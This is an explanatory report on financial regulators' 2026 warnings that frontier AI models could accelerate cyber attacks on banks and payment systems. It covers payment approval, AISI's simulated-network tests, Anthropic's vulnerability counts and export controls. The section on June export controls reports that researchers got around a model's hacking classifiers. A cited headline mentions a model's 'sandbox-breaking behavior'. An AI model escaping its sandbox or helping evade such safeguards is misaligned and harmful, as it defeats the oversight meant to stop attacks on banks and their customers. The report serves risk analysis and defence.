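# Financial regulators' warnings on frontier AI: cyber risk to the financial system and payments made by AI agents

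## Background: how a cyber attack can threaten the financial system, and how a payment is approved

In 2026 central banks and international financial bodies warned that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, could make cyber attacks on banks and payment systems faster, cheaper and more likely to hit many firms at once. Some of them also addressed agentic payments, which an AI agent starts for a person or a firm. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human input. Agentic payments raise the questions of who consented to a payment, how to trace it and who bears the loss if it was wrong.

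The warnings about cyber attacks concern systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and stops services the economy depends on. Most attacks carry no such risk. A bank that loses a day's business to criminals has a serious problem, and so do its customers, but other banks keep operating. Trouble spreads depending on how firms rely on one another and on their suppliers. The chance of preventing it depends partly on which authority is worried, because some can give orders while others can only publish warnings.

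### Who can warn and who can order

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but it has no power over any bank. Its reports open with a notice that its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". Its consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) therefore offers financial firms a "menu" of twelve practices rather than setting an international standard. The FSB's conclusions become legally binding only where national authorities write them into their own rules.

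Macroprudential bodies watch the financial system as a whole, while ordinary supervisors watch single firms. The UK's macroprudential body is the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), created after the 2008 crisis because policymakers concluded that supervising individual banks had not been enough. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, the FPC can give binding directions to the two main UK supervisors, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It can also make recommendations to them on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a supervisor that declines must give its reasons in public. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, a direction requires the supervisor to apply a measure to a class of firms. Directions can cover only a narrow range of subjects, which the Bank of England's *The contribution of the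 Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* lists as capital requirements, leverage and mortgage lending. None of these concerns software or cyber defence, so the FPC addresses those through recommendations, published expectations and stress tests.

The European Union's counterpart, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), has less power. It issues warnings, recommendations and opinions, which it calls "soft powers". It can address recommendations to the EU as a whole, member states, the European Commission or supervisors, and its *Recommendations* page describes an "act or explain" procedure for following them up. According to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*, the board has no binding powers over its member institutions.

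Supervisors are the bodies that can order a particular firm to take specific action. In June 2018 a partial failure at Visa Europe caused 5.2 million card transactions in the UK and elsewhere to be processed incorrectly. The Bank of England, which houses the FPC and also oversees payment systems, used its statutory powers to make the company carry out every recommendation of an independent review. Supervisors can also punish firms. In December 2022 the PRA and the FCA fined TSB, a British bank, £48.65 million over its botched move to a new IT platform in 2018. In the euro area the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, while in the United States several federal agencies share the work. A warning from the FSB or the ESRB changes what a bank does only if a supervisor or a legislature acts on it, or the bank itself chooses to.

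### How an outage becomes a financial problem

Operational resilience is regulators' term for a firm's ability to keep vital services running, or restore them in time, when systems fail. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) sets out how such a failure could become systemic. Payments can tolerate the least delay. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) expects the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption. In 2024, it had set such a limit only for payments.

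If a bank's systems go down and it cannot send payments, its customers cannot pay their suppliers, and firms on the other side of its trades cannot complete their own business. The Bank calls this operational contagion.

A cyber attack can next leave banks short of cash. Banks do not hold enough money to cover everything they will pay out in a day, so they rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. When one bank stops sending payments, the others receive less than they planned for, and even a sound bank can run short by the afternoon. Kotidis and Schreft measured this effect in a 2022 study that the Bank of England cites. After a cyber attack on a technology supplier in the United States, several banks struggled to send payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. Other banks received fewer payments as a result, but they kept the shortage from spreading further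 by drawing down their reserves or borrowing from the Federal Reserve or other banks.

An outage can also damage confidence. Customers and trading partners who see one bank fail may wonder whether a similar bank has the same weakness, and withdraw money or refuse to lend before they find out. Manual processing can stand in for a broken system and emergency borrowing can replace missing cash, but neither quickly restores trust. The Bank of England therefore considers loss of confidence the most likely way for an outage to cause financial instability, though it acknowledged that no operational incident in the UK had ever done so. Researchers have data on cash shortages, but the argument depends mostly on loss of confidence, and in 2024 that stage was still an inference.

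How far the damage from a cyber attack spreads depends on what firms have in common. If many use the same software, one flaw exposes all of them, as in the SolarWinds hack of 2020. If they depend on one supplier with no ready substitute, its failure disrupts them all. The damage is much smaller when substitutes exist. In November 2023 criminals hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, a Chinese bank, with ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. The broker handled trades in US government bonds for several important trading firms, but the disruption to the market was limited because traders had several other ways to do business.

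Operational weaknesses can also worsen a crisis that began elsewhere. In September 2022, British pension schemes had to send cash quickly to funds that had bought government bonds for them, partly with borrowed money. Slow approvals at the schemes and overloaded custody banks, which hold securities for others, delayed the transfers and added to forced selling. During such a crisis, the financial system could tolerate far less delay from a cyber attack than in normal conditions.

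### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known recent failure of a shared supplier was an accident at CrowdStrike, which sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect intrusions. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent Windows machines a routine update at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. The update was a data file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. A bug in the program that checks such files before release let a defective one through. When a customer's machine loaded the file, CrowdStrike's software tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. The company had trusted the file partly because earlier files of the same type had worked.

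CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had already crashed needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The crashes did more harm than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers were disproportionately large organisations running critical services.

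The outage affected finance, among other industries. An internal notice reproduced in the FCA's *Information on crowdstrike outage of 19 July* mentions financial firms and payment services, and the FCA chaired the British authorities' joint response for the sector. The FCA's later review, *CrowdStrike outage*, found that the effect varied widely from firm to firm, that no part of the sector fared worse than the rest, and that consumers suffered minimal harm. Some affected firms supplied other regulated firms and passed the disruption on to them. Firms that had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, worked out their exposure faster.

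The outage is good evidence that one faulty file can stop many institutions within minutes, but also that the system can withstand the disruption. An attack could well be harder to withstand. CrowdStrike quickly knew which file was at fault and wanted to help, while an intruder would not want to help and may still be inside firms' systems. After an attack, firms may also have to check whether anyone has altered their records. The Bank of England had warned a few months before the outage that doubts about data could stop firms from transacting and lengthen recovery.

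The FCA advised firms to test updates before installing them and to consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. This is sensible protection against a bad update, but it leaves some machines exposed for longer when the update is a patch, a fix for a security flaw.

### How a payment is approved

When someone buys shoes online by card, they give the payment instruction by entering the card details and pressing a button. The shop's payment service provider (a bank or other licensed firm that holds payment accounts or carries out payments) then sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. That bank may ask for authentication, which is proof that the person giving the instruction is who they claim to be. This is often a one-time code or a fingerprint in the bank's app for online payments, and usually a PIN or an unlocked phone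 in a shop.

Authorisation is the payer's consent to a specific payment, including its amount and the shop receiving it. The card industry uses the same word for the issuing bank's reply to the shop. Before replying, the bank's computers check that the card is valid, that the money or credit is available and that the purchase does not look like fraud, and they approve or decline within seconds. A bank can approve a payment to which its customer never consented, such as when a thief uses a stolen card.

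At this point the shop has been promised the money but has not received it. In clearing, the institutions exchange the details of the day's transactions and the network works out what each owes the others. Settlement is the transfer that pays those debts, and it is final once nobody can revoke it. The shop typically gets its money a day or more after the sale. If the shoes never arrive, or the buyer does not recognise the charge, the buyer can dispute it with the issuing bank, which may reclaim the money from the shop's side under the network's rules. The shop can contest this reversal, called a chargeback, for instance with evidence that the buyer passed the authentication check.

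With a bank transfer, the payer sends the money without a shop requesting it. Somebody paying a builder logs in to the bank (authentication), enters the builder's account details and an amount (instruction), then checks a summary and confirms (authorisation). In the UK and some other countries, the bank checks whether the name matches the account before sending the money. An everyday British transfer usually reaches the builder within seconds, and the banks settle the net amounts they owe each other at fixed times. Systems for very large payments, such as Fedwire, settle each payment individually and immediately across accounts at the central bank. The absence of these large transfers is what left other American banks short of cash.

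Disputes over transfers are harder to resolve because transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback. The payer's bank generally has to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, which may be gone by then. Payment law determines who bears the loss, and it differs between countries.

In both sequences, a person is expected to act at several points. They decide what to buy and from whom. The code, PIN or fingerprint is supposed to show that they are present, and pressing a button is supposed to show that they have seen the amount and agreed to it. If there is a dispute, the bank asks the customer what they remember agreeing to. Clearing and settlement, however, have been automated for decades and normally need no human judgement.

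Payment systems already allow payments that the customer doesn't approve one by one. With a standing order or a subscription, the customer agrees once to pay a named payee, and usually the amount or the schedule is fixed at that point. An AI agent told to book a cheap flight to Lisbon chooses the seller, the price and the time of payment itself, so it is much less clear that a customer who agreed to the task has also agreed to the payment.

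### What regulators expected before spring 2026

Regulators were concerned about cyber attacks well before they were concerned about frontier models. The ESRB described cyber risk as a source of systemic risk in reports in 2020 and 2022. Regulators later added AI to the factors that influence cyber risk, and they listed cyber risk as one of several concerns in their assessments of AI.

The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) named four main concerns, which were dependence on a few suppliers, markets moving in step because firms use similar models, cyber attacks, and the difficulty of checking what a model does and what data went into it. The report cited research in which language models broke into websites on their own. It expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term because attackers, unlike banks, would not wait for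 safeguards. But in a survey it quoted of central banks' cyber security experts, a majority thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks to their field.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) also had four headings, the last of which was cyber. The Bank said financial firms and attackers might enter an arms race, and that the overall effect on financial stability was uncertain. It noted that agentic systems were "not widespread at present".

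That October, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined how well authorities could spot these risks early. Based on 28 survey responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, the FSB concluded that monitoring was at an early stage. Many authorities collected general reports of cyber incidents, but it was hard to identify AI's role from them. The FSB's detailed case study covered reliance on a small number of AI suppliers.

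In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank replied that it was testing AI risks and that the tests would focus on herding, the tendency of traders to take the same positions. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), reports appeared that same spring of a few AI models that could find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, without a human guiding each step.

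## The AI models that changed regulators' assessment in spring 2026

Regulators changed their view mainly because of two models: Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI introduced the same month. Bailey (2026), the Governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in July that no earlier model had matched Mythos's cyber capability and that GPT-5.5 had also shown a "step change". He pointed to the length and complexity of the software tasks the models could finish. Breaking into a network takes many small tasks in a row, and a model that can write code, use tools and recover from its own mistakes gets much further without a person's help.

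The developers of Mythos and GPT-5.5 trained them mainly to write good code, and the models became skilled at finding flaws in code as a result. The ESRB reasoned that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could be even better, and that other developers would soon match Mythos and GPT-5.5. It therefore treated the two models as early examples of a broader class, and stronger models did follow within months.

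### The test called "The Last Ones"

Many of the measurements behind these judgements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its simpler cyber tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

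A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps a model completes and the tokens (fragments of text) it reads and writes. Developers charge by the token, so the token count roughly indicates what an attempt costs. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

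Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. By 13 May, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed, which focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. The models were still making progress when they reached the token limit, so AISI expected them to do better with a higher limit.

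The ESRB said of these results that models from late 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, while the newest could complete every step on the same budget. Comparing an average with the best runs makes the jump look larger than it was. The April version of Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average, about twice the earlier figure.

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend implied. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because its test had too few long tasks. Only six were of eight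 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. For most tasks, AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long a person would need, having timed people on little more than a third. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, implied a similar figure of 4.2 months.

### What the simulation left out

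The network in "The Last Ones" was small, lacked common defensive tools, and had nobody monitoring it. AISI gave the models initial access to the network, told them to attack, and did not penalize them for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

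For a bank, the simulation's lack of alarms probably matters most. A model that finished 3 runs in 10 faced no consequences for the other 7. Against a bank with a competent security team, any one of those failures could reveal the intruder and lead the bank to shut them out. Bailey cited other evidence that the most advanced models still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. Failure is less likely to deter criminals who attack many small firms and don't care which one they break into.

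Bailey also thought that cost might hold back attackers with few resources, but published prices suggest it is a weak barrier to a single attack. Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June, cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At those prices, a run that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 and $5,000. An organised criminal group could easily afford that, although a campaign against hundreds of firms would cost far more.

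"The Last Ones" also did not test whether a model could stop payments across a financial system, which would take more than controlling a company's network.

### Stronger models and a harder network

AISI spent the following months building harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately leave a way for an attacker to take it over.

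AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that, of three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

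This partly answers the objection to the spring results. AISI's April findings applied only to weakly defended networks, but by December two models had taken over a better-secured one through weaknesses that nobody had planted. "Zero Energy" is still a simulation, and success in it does not prove that a model could stay hidden inside a bank whose staff were looking for it. Even so, the gap between the tests and reality, which Bailey treated as a limiting factor in July, had narrowed considerably by December.

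### The 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities

Anthropic's search for flaws in real software is a different kind of evidence, because people already depend on that software and it wasn't built as a test. The company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found 23,019 vulnerabilities by 22 May. Bailey repeated the figure in his letter and described them as candidate vulnerabilities.

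Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produces, before anyone has reviewed the findings. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a real flaw and rates how serious it is. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) compared the 23,019 candidates with the 1,726 flaws that Anthropic listed as confirmed, which is less than 8% of the total. Most of the others were still waiting to be checked.

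Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its candidate flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and judged that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. The model was therefore more reliable at finding flaws than at rating their severity. Anthropic estimated from these rates that the 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity, which assumes that the reviewed candidates were typical of the rest.

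Even a confirmed flaw may be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's confirmed total includes flaws that someone had already reported or that a project's maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is rarely reachable. In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that maintainers seemed to have fixed some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Another firm, AISLE, had found one of these flaws and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

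A flaw becomes dangerous when someone has an exploit, a working method of attacking through it. Mythos Preview produced exploits for some of the flaws it found. One was for a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the previous generation. The ratio is rough because the two versions of Firefox differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

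By 2 November, the count had risen further, to 37,966 candidate flaws found by Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629. People check and repair flaws far more slowly than the models find them, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of how much danger a bank is in at a given moment.

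### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview rather than putting it on general sale. It wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The access programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let large technology, cloud, security and financial firms, among others, find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic said the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. In June the company announced that it would expand the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

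OpenAI took a more open approach. Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But OpenAI kept its specialised cyber model for a controlled-access programme called Daybreak. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

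Both approaches involve the same trade-off, because a model that helps a bank's security team look for flaws in the bank's systems could also help a criminal look for them. The companies therefore had to decide whom to trust with the models, and they began mainly with American institutions. Institutions in some EU countries still had no access when the ESRB wrote its July note, which added to the ESRB's concern about Europe's dependence on foreign models.

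### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic said both were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

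Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

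The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that the method had not exposed the abilities that set Mythos apart. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, though this also meant refusing more harmless requests. On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations while it negotiated access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

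The law firm Mayer Brown considered the order unprecedented because the department treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Whether or not the order was lawful, a bank that had built its defences around one of these models would have lost access to it overnight, without warning and through no fault of its own.

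### Access at the end of 2026

Anthropic reorganised its programmes in October. Security professionals apply for one of three tiers, depending on their work, and each tier includes the company's most capable models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic, 2026). The versions on general sale block most cyber work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards were as strong as before. At the end of November, verified security teams in the American public sector could also use Mythos 5.2 through a government version of Amazon's cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, Anthropic, 2026).

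Vetting customers works only while the company controls the model, so it cannot restrict who uses open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, alter them and remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Bailey warned that month that it was only a matter of time before the new capabilities spread through open-weight models.

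They did so before the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Mythos 5 with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on three new simulated networks that are better secured than "The Last Ones". The two models performed about equally well, but neither could complete AISI's hardest test. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners.

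## The European Systemic Risk Board's account of how faster attacks become systemic

In July 2026 developers still reserved their most capable cyber models for approved customers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) examined what would happen to the EU's financial system once attackers had similar models. Its General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 25 June the General Board adopted a formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026). The accompanying note is the fullest official explanation of how faster attacks could threaten the whole financial system.

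Most cyber attacks on the financial sector have hurt only one firm. The ESRB says this is because attacks rarely succeed and seldom overlap, and because coordinating an attack on many firms takes time and skill. It argues that frontier models weaken all of these protections.

### Cheaper attacks and more attackers

A criminal group can use a frontier model to do work that used to require specialists. The model can scan widely used software for flaws, combine several minor ones into a serious one, write the exploit and adapt it to a particular bank. Once inside the bank's network, it can move from one machine to the next. The ESRB concludes that people who could not previously mount an advanced attack will be able to do so on a fairly low budget, so banks will have to take many more potential attackers seriously.

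It does not estimate how many more. An increase is plausible, since an organised criminal group could easily afford a long attempt at the prices Anthropic charged in June.

Defence does not become cheaper in the same way. Security tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one, so the extra burden falls hardest on small institutions. These institutions are connected to larger firms, and the ESRB warns that the least well defended among them may affect the stability of the whole system. It suggests that firms could share some of the cost by extending existing joint defence schemes to include frontier models.

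### More flaws than banks can rank

Bank staff assess each flaw by how severe it is, how likely someone is to exploit it, what the affected system does and whether other protections already cover it. They fix the worst flaws immediately and the rest later. This works as long as serious flaws are rare, because each assessment takes time and depends on the bank's own systems.

If models find many critical flaws, the ranking no longer produces a short list. Low-ranked flaws also become more dangerous, because a model may be able to chain several together. The ESRB expects banks to have to choose between patching quickly, which risks breaking something, and testing properly while known flaws stay open. It sees a similar problem when intrusions become more frequent. A bank can have people investigate each alarm, which gives intruders more time inside, or let software shut systems down automatically,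 which may stop a service that customers need.

This part of the argument has good evidence behind it. Anthropic's figures from November show such a queue one stage earlier, before there is a patch for banks to install. Open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### The shrinking delay between disclosure and attack

Defenders have traditionally had time to respond to newly found software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time, often 90 days, for a patch before making the flaw public. Even then, the published description may show only that an attack is possible in theory, so an attacker still has to write a working exploit and adapt it to a real target.

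The ESRB says that this last stage took human experts days or weeks, and that frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. In its note, the ESRB also says that the time between the first use of an exploit and its widespread, automated use has shrunk from weeks to hours. Both changes give a bank less time to protect itself, which the ESRB calls a "collapse of defensive time buffers".

Faster attacks can expose a bank that patches as quickly as it did before. Suppose a bank installs a patch 14 days after a flaw becomes public. If attackers need 30 days to produce an exploit, the bank is patched 16 days before they finish. If they need one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days. Halving its patching time to seven days would still leave it exposed for six. Anyone with the exploit can keep trying while the bank is exposed, but to succeed they must still reach the vulnerable system and get past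 the bank's other defences.

Patches can help attackers. By comparing a program before and after an update, an attacker can see which code the maker changed, and therefore where the flaw probably was. According to the ESRB, even current AI models can consistently do this in a very short time. Once a patch is published, banks have to test and install it before attackers work out the flaw from it. The ESRB describes "unpatchable time windows" in which banks cannot do so in time.

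EU rules add to the delay by requiring financial firms to test changes before making them. Testing is useful because a hurried patch can itself cause an outage. The ESRB cites the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which by some estimates cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

Faster patching also doesn't protect against a zero-day flaw, because no patch exists yet. If attackers use their own models to find such flaws, a bank has to rely on detecting the intrusion, limiting the damage and recovering.

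### Why failures coincide

More banks might suffer attacks, but each could still recover on its own. The ESRB uses "systematic" for the risk that many firms come under attack independently, and "systemic" for the risk that attacks together impair the EU's financial system. Shared technology is the main link between the two. Banks often run the same or very similar software and depend on a small number of cloud, security and AI companies, so a flaw in a widely used product can expose many of them at once.

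Another invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 20 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the probability that ten or more firms fail in the same year is about 1.7 in a million billion. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten firms out of 20, but the chance that any particular ten all fail is only 0.01 to the power of ten.

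Now suppose that all 20 firms depend on one component, which fails in 1% of years, and that every firm fails when it does. The chance that ten or more fail together is then 1%. Each firm's own risk is unchanged, so a supervisor who examined the firms one by one would notice no difference.

More frequent attacks have a much smaller effect in this example. If each firm's risk rose tenfold, to 10%, and failures stayed independent, the chance of ten or more firms failing together would still be only about seven in a million. But failures could be linked even without shared software, because an attacker who can target 20 firms with few resources may choose to attack them all on the same day. The ESRB expects frontier models to make such coordination easier.

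Real firms fall between these extremes. They configure the same software differently and install updates at different times, so a flaw in one product rarely disables every firm that uses it. The ESRB is most concerned about financial market infrastructures, the systems through which banks pay one another and complete trades, because firms have few alternatives if one stops working.

Supervisors also have incomplete information about the technology that financial firms have in common. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss suppliers and open-source components further down the chain. A bank can do little on its own about a flaw in a product that its supplier's supplier uses, so the ESRB wants software makers, AI companies, banks and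 authorities to coordinate their response.

The last step is a loss of confidence. Even short outages, if they are frequent or hit several firms at once, may persuade customers that the system is fragile and lead them to move their money elsewhere. The ESRB also describes slower damage, in which a bank spends more each year on security, earns less, and becomes less able to withstand other shocks. It offers no new data on how customers or investors would react, so this part of its argument is an inference, as was a similar argument the Bank of England made in 2024.

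### The three scenarios

The note ends with three hypothetical scenarios in order of severity. The ESRB assigns no probability to any of them and says they are not predictions.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to steal from institutions with weak defences, mainly small banks, crypto companies and other non-bank financial firms. Most banks lose little, but one fails and goes into resolution, the procedure authorities use to deal with a failing bank. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage, and some go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which drives out more money. The wider harm comes from people's reaction to the attacks, which remain local.

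In the next scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy on large EU banks and financial authorities. Within three months they have access to most of these institutions. The banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise, while central banks see more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that they have kept the intruders out. Payments continue normally. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to anticipate European banks' plans and win business from them.

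In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and prepares an attack on payment, clearing and settlement systems. Intelligence services expect the state to target the defence industry, energy and water instead. When the state fears that the model is about to leak, it attacks early, spreads disinformation to frighten the public, and passes the model to criminals and activists to add to the disruption. The systems' backup arrangements cannot cope, and the damage is systemic.

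Of the ESRB's scenarios, only this last one ends in a sudden, system-wide failure, and it requires much more than a capable model. A state must want the disruption, its intruders must go undetected in several well-defended systems, and intelligence services must misjudge the target.

All three scenarios also assume that attackers have frontier models while EU institutions lack proper access to comparable ones. That assumption became weaker in November 2026, when Moonshot AI released an open-weight model about as good at cyber attacks as Mythos 5. Both European banks and criminals can download it. The espionage scenario also requires a few states to keep such capabilities to themselves, which the release makes less likely.

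### Dependence on American and Chinese developers

The ESRB is concerned about access to frontier models because most of the leading developers are American and some, such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, are Chinese. It names France's Mistral as the only prominent developer with headquarters in the EU. European banks that want to use the best available model to find flaws in their own systems therefore depend on a foreign company to sell it and a foreign government to allow the sale.

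The US export controls on Anthropic's two newest models in June showed how suddenly access could end. The ESRB's note, dated July, still described European access as revoked, although the US had already lifted the controls. But Christine Lagarde, who heads both the European Central Bank (ECB) and the ESRB, said in a speech at the start of October that one of the models was still available only to organisations vetted by the US administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

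The ESRB fears that such interruptions could become permanent. Governments have restricted exports of encryption, advanced chips and rare earth minerals, and they could do the same with AI models that have cyber capabilities. A government could also threaten to cut off access to pressure the EU. Even without a threat, banks elsewhere would have better tools, and investors who considered European banks poorly defended might charge them more for funding or take their business to other countries.

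The ESRB calls for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models, but does not specify who should take these measures. It warns that giving access to only some countries or types of institution would fragment the EU's single market in finance. The note also suggests using the EU's AI Act, which applies to foreign developers once they place a model on the EU market. The Act could help authorities set conditions for models on sale in Europe, but it would be much less useful against a government that forbids the sale.

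Open-weight models reduce part of the problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a bank has already downloaded, whatever happens to the next version. But they are some months behind the best closed models. Given how quickly the ESRB thinks attackers can act, that lag is a serious disadvantage if an attacker has the newer model.

### How strong is the attackers' advantage?

The note's boldest claim is that defenders' constraints will give attackers a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. Elsewhere in the note, the ESRB is more cautious, writing of a "potential capability gap" and saying that models "may" give attackers an advantage. In the formal warning, the ESRB says that gains in attack "are likely to outweigh the benefits" for defence, and does not use the word "decisive".

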